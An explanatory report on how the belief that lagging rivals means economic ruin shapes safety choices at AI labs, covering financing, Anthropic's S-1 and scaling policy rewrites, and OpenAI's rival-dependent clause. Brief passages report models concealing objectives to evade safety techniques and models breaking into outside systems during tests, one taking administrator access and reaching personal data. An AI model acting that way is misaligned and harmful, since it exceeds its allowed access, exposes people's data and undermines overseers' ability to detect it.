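# How claims that falling behind means economic ruin shape safety decisions at AI labs

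## What the claim says and which safety decisions it can affect

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense for the company to make such a commitment alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprinted the remark.

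Kaplan's remark draws on a belief common in the AI industry, that whoever loses its place in AI development will suffer lasting economic ruin. This report calls it the falling-behind claim. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, often make this claim, as do their investors and governments. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The claim can affect safety decisions because careful work takes time, and anyone who believes the claim will see a serious economic risk in taking that time. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

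### Three versions of the claim

The business version of the claim is that a lab that falls behind will lose its business, because customers will move to a better model, revenue will fall, and investors will stop funding the next round of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a strong form of this claim in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI.

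The influence version is also about a lab, but here the lab loses its say over safety. Anthropic argued in its revised policy that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Responsible developers would then "lose their ability to do safety research", in the passage that PC Gamer quoted. This isn't strictly a claim about economic ruin, but it relies on one, because a lab without money cannot train frontier models to study.

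The national version of the claim is that a country that lags in AI will lose prosperity and power. Anthropic pointed to this idea's influence in Washington when it explained its new policy, writing that the policy environment had "shifted toward prioritising AI competitiveness and economic growth" (quoted by Firstpost). This describes what officials want, and Anthropic could say it without sharing their view.

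Any of these can be true while the other two are false. If only the business version is true, a lab could go bankrupt and wipe out its shareholders with very little loss to the country, because competitors in the same city would hire its researchers and take over its customers. The lab may even continue to influence safety after it closes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted written safety policies after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and they trace laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to those policies.

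If only the influence version holds, a lab in fourth place could make a reasonable profit from cheap, slightly dated models while nobody at the leading labs or in government asked its opinion. In the national version, a country could grow weaker because it lacked leading AI, while its one domestic lab stayed comfortably profitable in a protected home market and published safety methods that foreign labs used. Conversely, a country might prosper on rented models, much as most countries fly aircraft they do not build.

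In late May 2026, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Both companies are American, so this did not put the United States behind another country. An argument that America must stay ahead of China therefore gives OpenAI no particular reason to hurry past Anthropic. People who use the national version of the claim to defend one lab's schedule must also assume that the country's place in the race depends on that lab's.

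### How a frontier lab is financed

The business version of the claim gets much of its force from how labs raise money. A young lab starts with venture rounds, in which investors privately buy shares they hope will be worth far more later. The sums are now very large. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May round.

The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres, invest in labs and sell them compute. Compute is the computing power labs use to train and run models, and it is their largest cost. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that between 2023 and 2025 Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, and it has agreed a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3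 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by the three cloud companies, which also compete with it for users.

Labs then sign multi-year compute contracts. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the S-1, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $800 billion, including about $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips through the chip company Broadcom. Finally, a lab can sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

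A lab pays for chips and training before a model earns anything, and by the time the model sells, the lab is already paying for a larger successor. It therefore needs new capital before it has earned back the old. OpenAI, for example, spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), Stan describes a July 2026 presentation in which OpenAI projected about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030. It expected revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, but it also expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in over those years. Partners would finance much of the building on top of that.

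Funders will supply the $278 billion only if they find the $350 billion believable, and a lab's place in the race can affect whether they do. In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of its GPT-6.2 model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

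Anthropic is in a different position because it does not need new money to cover old losses. It recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that had become more valuable as the company did. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. By Parekh's figures, compute and infrastructure cost it $2.51 for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

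Anthropic does need growth. That cash plus the whole $81.3 billion from the share sale comes to $213 billion, about a quarter of what Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. The rest has to come from future sales or investors. Commitments of this size also make caution more expensive, because a lab that holds back a finished model for six months generally keeps paying for its chips.

### Safety frameworks and the people who can change them

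A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which protections those abilities require. Frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. For models that reach it, the company promises filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who gets access, and security against model theft.

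Some of these promises are unilateral commitments, which apply regardless of what a lab's rivals do. Others are rival-dependent, meaning that how strongly they bind the lab depends on what other developers do. The two can be hard to tell apart. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's earlier framework read as a set of unilateral commitments, but that a footnote let the company lower its protections if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without similar protections.

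A lab writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board unanimously approved the February 2026 rewrite, according to the TIME report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The rewrite did not need a regulator's agreement. A lab cannot amend statutes, however, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties.

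Whoever controls the board has the power to change a framework. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors therefore have legal room to turn down profit for the sake of safety. But the law doesn't set how much they should turn down, and a director who sincerely believed the influence version could cite the same public purpose as a reason to speed up.

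A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026, it has also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's S-1 filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

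### The decisions at stake

Fear of falling behind could affect at least seven kinds of safety decision. Some of them never appear in a framework.

- Thresholds. A lab chooses where to set a threshold and then judges whether a model has crossed it. If crossing means costly protections or a pause, the lab has a reason not to declare it, an incentive that Anthropic itself gave as grounds for its rewrite. The judgment leaves room for this. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult".
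- Testing time. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months. It said that this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but it also means that more development can happen between tests.
- Staff and compute for safety. Chips that run safety experiments cannot at the same moment train the next model or serve customers. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which its February framework did not do.
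- Release dates. A lab can ship a model as soon as it works or hold it until the safeguards are ready. It can also use a model internally for months before the public sees it, so a late release is not always a cautious one.
- Pausing. A lab can stop training or stop deployment. Anthropic's framework now says that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is a permission and no longer a promise.
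- Permitted uses. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, recounts. Ordinary enforcement costs money too. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.
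- Support for regulation. A lab that fears its rivals might oppose rules that slow it down. It might equally ask for rules that slow everyone. By Mowshowitz's account Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself, but wants most other forms of pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up) to apply across the industry.

### Cause, justification and message

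When a lab mentions its competitors in making one of these decisions, the mention can play three roles. It may describe a cause, if the lab feared losing ground and would have decided otherwise with weaker rivals. It may be a justification that the lab offers after deciding for some other reason. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's rewrite, has said that some of the highest security standards are not currently possible. A lab that had promised protections of that grade would have had reason to revise the promise even without competitors. Or the mention may be an attempt to persuade investors to buy shares, or to persuade officials either to hold off on regulating or to regulate everyone at once.

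One sentence can serve all of these roles at once, and Kaplan's perhaps did, but each role leaves different evidence. If competition is the cause, a lab's choices should shift when its rivals gain or lose ground. A justification tends to appear after the documents that record the decision. A message changes with its audience, so it helps to compare what a lab tells a magazine with what it tells a regulator or its own staff.

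Companies are less likely to invent a danger in an S-1 than in an interview, because US law punishes them for misleading investors. But the same law also gives them an incentive to list every danger they can think of. Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1, and they range from reliance on a few large customers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan quotes. Anthropic's warning to investors about strong competitors shows that it thought the risk worth disclosing, but not that the risk changed a release date.

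Five positions recur in the debate over the claim. Many investors hold that a lab that falls behind cannot catch up. Some labs defend safety promises that depend on what rivals do. Many officials hold that a country that falls behind loses prosperity and power. Critics reply that talk of a race benefits the people who promote it and is self-fulfilling. Others think incentives would lead labs to cut safety even if nobody talked about a race. These groups disagree about whether falling behind ruins an AI company, whether competition led labs to change their safety rules and practice, whether government partnerships loosen or tighten labs' limits, and whether rival labs can slow down together.

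## The investors' case: a lab that falls behind cannot catch up

Investors in frontier labs argue that a lab that falls behind cannot catch up, because each advantage the leading lab wins helps pay for the next. The lagging lab would then have less money to spend on catching up and a wider gap to close. Tough competition alone would not have this effect, since airlines also compete fiercely and can usually recover from a bad year.

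### How a lead can pay for itself

The cycle begins with capital, which buys compute. A rich lab can buy more chips and order them years ahead at lower prices. Anthropic recently paid more because it bought late. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes the amended S-1 that the company filed on November 2. Anthropic blamed the quarter's loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab that suppliers don't trust with long contracts would always pay the higher price.

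A lab with plenty of compute can then build a better model. It can train larger models and run more experiments to learn which training methods work before using one in a large run.

A better model brings revenue. By Anthropic's own measure, its existing customers were spending about nine times as much by the end of September 2026 as a year earlier, and about 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Customers also bring data. Programmers who use a coding model accept some of its work and correct the rest, and the lab can train on the corrections where its contracts allow. A better model also attracts talented researchers, who want to work at a lab with chips and rising shares.

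All of this attracts more capital, and timing may matter as much as quality. When Anthropic began the process of going public in June, analysts were arguing that the first lab to do so might gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI share sales at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic went first. It opened its roadshow, the meetings at which a company pitches its shares to investors, hoping to raise $64 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*). Demand was strong enough for it to set a price of $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). It raised $81.3 billion in the same month that OpenAI was struggling to close a much smaller private round. This fits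 the analysts' argument, although OpenAI's disappointing model launch would explain its trouble just as well.

Revenue depends less on model quality than the cycle suggests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Claude Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% that quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Mowshowitz calls this "not good growth", and it was slower than in previous quarters, but it doesn't look like the start of a downward spiral.

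A lead in model quality may be short. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, says that leads on benchmarks (standard tests of model ability) have a half-life of six to twelve months. Taken literally, a twelve-month half-life would leave 1/8 of a lead after three years, and a six-month half-life would leave 1/64. PitchBook's analysts think the lasting advantage comes from the difficulty of switching. They say that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has 54% of the business market for AI coding, and that customers have built it so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that swapping in another model does not displace it.

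Switching costs help the current leader, but they weaken the claim that a short delay is fatal, because customers who find it hard to leave will tend to stay while their supplier catches up. A lab with many such customers should be able to survive a few months in second place. The claim is much more plausible for a new lab that has no customers yet.

### What recursive self-improvement adds

If leads in model quality fade within a year or so, investors need a reason to expect the next lead to last, and recursive self-improvement could be that reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual handover to AI, which began with chatbots that wrote short snippets of code and continued with agents that edit whole files. In a possible future stage called "closing the loop", Claude would continuously improve Claude. Anthropic says that it has not reached that stage and that reaching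 it isn't inevitable. Its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did between 2021 and 2025.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a team can write eight times as much code and learn nothing new. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated in a November 2026 report that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, adds that Anthropic did not let METR publish many of the important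 data points, and that a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate. Neither caution makes the estimate wrong, and the blogger accepts that a crude form of self-improvement is under way.

This acceleration would widen an existing lead. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, and A's newest model doubles the speed of A's research. Over the next three months, A does what would have taken six months at the old speed. B does three months' worth and reaches the point where A started, so it is now six months behind at the old speed. If A's next model doubles the speed again, the gap grows to 24 months by the time B reaches A's previous position. A customer comparing the two labs' products would see B falling further behind.

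However, B still reaches each doubling three months after A does. So recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a very large one without making it permanent. For B never to catch up, something must also stop it from following the same path. A might buy the scarce chips that B needs, or win so many customers that nobody will finance a lab with a visibly worse product. Both involve the capital cycle, so the two halves of the investors' case are much stronger together.

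But B can hire A's researchers and read what A publishes, and it knows which of A's approaches worked. These advantages shorten its three months. Secrecy would lengthen that time. A lab that does most of its research with its own unreleased models can keep more of its methods secret than one that depends on thousands of employees who can change jobs.

### Fundraising before the S-1

Versions of this argument are older than ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, its founders realised in early 2017 that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, would take vast amounts of compute. They would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise, so the founders, including Elon Musk, concluded that they needed a for-profit company.

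OpenAI's founders measured themselves against Google, which owned the rival lab DeepMind. According to OpenAI's timeline of its later quarrel with Musk, he said in January 2018 that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" unless it merged with his car company, Tesla. The founders' emails from that period include a plan to fund AI research by selling self-driving cars and trucks, with the remark that nothing else seemed capable of matching Google's capital within a decade. In December, after leaving the board, Musk wrote to them that OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was 0% without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He said that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later, OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money and pay them a capped profit.

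OpenAI published these emails while it was fighting Musk in court, and it picked ones showing that he also wanted a for-profit company. The selection is partisan, but the emails date from the time of the decision and were not written for the public. The writers feared irrelevance more than bankruptcy. OpenAI had no shareholders who stood to lose money, and Musk's stated reason for leaving was that Google needed a relevant competitor. The founders held the influence version of the claim, described earlier, and needed capital to gain that influence. OpenAI's later success does not prove Musk wrong, because his 0% estimate applied to an OpenAI that failed to find the money.

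Microsoft feared falling behind in AI even though it had plenty of money. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Bill Gates. Parts of the email and Nadella's reply are preserved in a court exhibit, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019). Scott admitted that he had dismissed the AI labs while they competed at playing games, but he became "very, very worried" after looking into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in training models.

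His main example was BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Microsoft could copy Google's design, but it still took about six months to train the large version because its infrastructure was not up to the job. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models. Scott could see the results in Google Search, where one measure of how well it answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

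Nadella forwarded the email to the finance chief that evening, saying it explained "why I want us to do this". Microsoft's deal with OpenAI came the following month, according to Quartz.

The emails are about as strong as evidence of sincere fear gets, because two executives wrote them in confidence, before the decision, with nobody to impress. They support only part of the investors' case, though. Scott's account confirms that a delay in training delays products, and that a rival uses the time to move further ahead. But the shortage he described was of infrastructure and experience, which Microsoft's cash had not fixed, so turning capital into compute and then into a better model is less automatic than it looks. Microsoft also responded to being years behind by buying into a lab that was not, so a laggard may be able to buy a place near the front, but only if it has enough money. Nothing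 in the unredacted parts of the emails concerns safety.

Anthropic's early pitch put more weight on self-improvement. In 2023 a leaked presentation showed the company offering investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). That same year, Anthropic publicly warned that using advanced AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. The institute, which campaigns against the pursuit of recursive self-improvement, presents the two statements as proof that the company was two-faced. A more charitable reading is that Anthropic thought self-teaching AI was both valuable and dangerous, and told investors about the value and the public about the danger. Either way, the company was pitching self-improving AI to investors at least three years before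 its S-1.

### What Anthropic tells investors in its S-1

Anthropic's S-1 of October 26, 2026 is the fullest statement of the investors' case that a frontier lab has made under legal liability. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges its success will depend largely on building the most capable models. Anthropic is telling shareholders that it may not prosper without the best model, or one close to it, whereas a carmaker can prosper without making the best car. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

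Anthropic then puts self-improving AI at the centre of its plans. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, calls closing the loop its core business plan. Anthropic goes further in the November amendment. It says internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo). An investor who believes in the cycle will read that as a reason to buy, but Anthropic lists it among the risk factors, and meeting the definition triggers additional safety rules.

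Nolan quotes Anthropic on some of the dangers. The company's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, could corrupt the work meant to catch it. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned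 tasks.

Mills quotes the sentence most relevant to safety decisions, in which Anthropic concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. The company has also told shareholders that its business depends on having the best model. If safety measures fall behind, its commercial interest in advancing capabilities will therefore conflict with safety.

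Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, so that it can "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Both can be right, because the disclosures go well beyond what any earlier company has told investors but sound mild next to the chief executive's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

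Anthropic uses safety as a selling point on the cover of its IPO filing, where it describes its legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to safety and responsibility and points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Businesses that worry about what an AI agent might do with their data may well pay extra for such a supplier. But the same legal form lets directors give up some of the shareholders' returns, and the filing also describes ways that safety could hurt the business. The dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company also warns its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates to investors how much it would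 be willing to give up for safety.

### The underinvestment calculation

A lab can buy too little compute or too much, and Mills finds both risks in Anthropic's S-1. Anthropic admits that it has underestimated its needs before, and warns that if it overestimates future demand, it could end up paying for expensive idle equipment. Some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put it in default on others. Investors who favour heavy spending accept that buying too much is costly, but they think buying too little is much worse.

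Simple arithmetic supports them, if the inputs are right. Every figure in what follows is illustrative unless a source is named. Let L be what a lab loses if it is left behind for good, W the money it wastes if it overspends, and p the chance that a lead, once won, is permanent. A lab that holds back suffers L only if leads turn out to be permanent, so its expected loss is pL. A lab that spends heavily wastes W only if they turn out not to be, so its expected loss is (1 − p)W. Spending is the better bet when

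pL > (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p > W / (L + W).

With L at $2 trillion and W at $200 billion, the threshold is 200 / 2,200, or about 9%. Someone who thought it 85% likely that leads are temporary would still spend, because the expected loss is $170 billion from spending and $300 billion from holding back. A W of this size is plausible. Anthropic's amended filing puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and a quarter of that would be about $224 billion.

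So a believer only needs to show that falling behind might be ruinous, which makes the argument hard to counter with evidence. If PitchBook is right about how fast benchmark leads fade, the record so far suggests a low p. But that record predates recursive self-improvement, so it can't rule out a one-in-eleven chance that the next lead will last.

The rule generously assumes that a lab that spends will win. Suppose instead that three equally strong labs all spend heavily and only one can take the permanent lead. Each has a one-in-three chance, and a lab that spends and loses suffers both L and W. Spending pays only if p/3 exceeds 9%, so p must exceed 27%. With five such labs, p must exceed 45%. The argument therefore gets weaker for each lab investors fund as more of them believe it.

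The size of L depends on whose losses are counted. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which for Anthropic came to $965 billion in May. With that figure for L and the same W, the threshold for a lab that is sure of winning rises from 9% to 17%. The rule also treats underinvestment as irreversible, but Anthropic had bought too little compute and made up the shortage in its third quarter at a high price. The expense kept the quarter from being profitable, but Anthropic kept its position. A poorer lab might not have been able to pay.

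### Applying the rule to a safety delay

Now suppose that a lab is choosing whether to hurry, rather than whether to spend. It has finished a model and could release it now or hold it back for several months of safety work. If the delay would make the lab fall behind and leads are permanent, the lab loses L by waiting. If leads are temporary, the lab gains nothing from hurrying and bears the ordinary costs of a rushed release, H, such as lawsuits, emergency repairs and annoyed customers. Hurrying is better when pL > (1 − p)H. If H is $20 billion and L is still $2 trillion, the threshold for p falls to about 1%.

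A lab that reasons this way will skip almost any delay, because ordinary harm is tiny compared with a $2 trillion loss. This can happen even if nobody involved is reckless or dislikes safety, as long as they count only the costs that appear in company accounts.

The answer changes if hurrying also adds a small chance, c, of a catastrophe that costs K. Hurrying is then better only when

pL > (1 − p)H + cK.

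If p is 10%, the left side is $200 billion and the ordinary harm is $18 billion, so delay is the better choice once cK exceeds $182 billion. If K is $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's economic output, delay is better when hurrying adds more than about 0.18 percentage points, or one in 550, to the chance of catastrophe. If K includes only the $2 trillion that the lab stands to lose, hurrying has to add more than about 9 percentage points.

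A lab that waits a few months may keep its place, particularly if its customers find it hard to leave, and this strengthens the case for delay. If the chance of losing its place is only one in five, the thresholds drop by a factor of about nine.

| Chance that the delay costs the lab its place | Delay is better if hurrying adds more than this to the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe | Delay is better if hurrying adds more than this to the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe |
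|---|---|---|
| Certain | 9.1% | 0.18% |
| One in five | 1.0% | 0.02% |

*Illustrative figures, with p at 10%, L at $2 trillion and H at $20 billion.*

Nobody knows c for any real release. Amodei's 10% to 25% is an estimate of the total danger from AI, and one hurried model would account for only part of it. But if that part were a fiftieth of the lower figure, or 0.2%, delay would be the better choice in every case in the right-hand column.

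The choice of column matters more than any of the numbers here, and it depends on who would bear the losses. A company can't lose more than it has, so others would bear the rest. Insurance would normally make the company pay for some of those remaining losses through premiums that rise with the danger, but Anthropic says in its S-1 that individual insurers, and possibly the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Chakravorti objects that the filing covers what Anthropic's shareholders could lose because of AI but leaves out what everyone else could lose, and proposes that the company publish a second document for the public. Investors who apply the rule to their own money will use the left-hand column, though the directors of a public benefit corporation are legally free to use the right-hand one.

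A lab's leaders could accept the right-hand column and still decide to hurry. In the formula, c is how much this lab's haste raises the danger to the world, which depends on what happens while the lab waits. If a rival with weaker safeguards would release a similar model in the same month anyway, waiting might lower the danger very little, or even raise it.

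## The labs' case for safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic builds its case for rival-dependent commitments on this possibility, that a careful lab which waits may only let a careless one go first. The argument appears in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February rewrite. It has four steps:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on every developer of advanced AI.
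2. If one lab pauses to build safeguards, the others can carry on without them.
3. The labs with the weakest protections then set the pace, while the lab that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. So a lab that promises to pause whatever its rivals do could make the world less safe by keeping its promise.

The argument depends on a forecast. Anthropic writes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence when it updated the policy in July.

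### Anthropic's promises before and after

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024 it widened this exception with the footnote mentioned earlier, about competitors without similar protections. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also press the US government to regulate.

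Anthropic's promises therefore also depended on rivals before the rewrite, but the default has changed. The company used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors did not have them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the weaker protections now stay in place in that case instead of the strong ones.

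Anthropic used to include security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model among its own future requirements, but now presents it as a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. But for AI that can automate AI research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level".

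Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, contains three promises about competitors. Two of them cover only "highly capable" models. Models count as highly capable if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further.

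| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it matches them |
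| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | Nothing specific to this situation | No, but it "would strongly consider" pausing |

*The first three rows summarise Appendix A. The fourth is the case it leaves uncovered.*

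The promises to delay don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case the whole argument is about. One careless competitor is enough to create that case, even if every other lab has excellent safeguards. The promises also require clear or strong evidence about rivals, so they don't apply when that evidence is lacking, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. The February version did not say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing. The company added that in April, in a revision it called "mostly clarificatory".

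Anthropic may soon be in the case its promises don't cover. It told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. OpenAI's models are too close to Anthropic's for Anthropic to have clear evidence that it is alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks) "an aspirational north star". If OpenAI cannot yet make a strong safety argument for its own models, Anthropic could cross its threshold for automated research without having promised to delay anything.

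### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's exception is one short section of its safety framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has two main thresholds. "High" models significantly increase existing dangers, and OpenAI promises not to deploy them without sufficient safeguards. "Critical" models bring dangers of a new kind, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. But if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of danger, on four conditions:

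- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because others do or may. The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a rival that releases a dangerous system. Under the framework itself, a rival's unreleased model could be enough, though OpenAI would find it hard to confirm what safeguards it had.

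Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions don't apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

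The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025), though in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blogger who is generally scathing about the company called the section good. The blogger did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought promising to announce any change was better than making it silently. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

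OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026. One unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI thought that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The old version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating under it.

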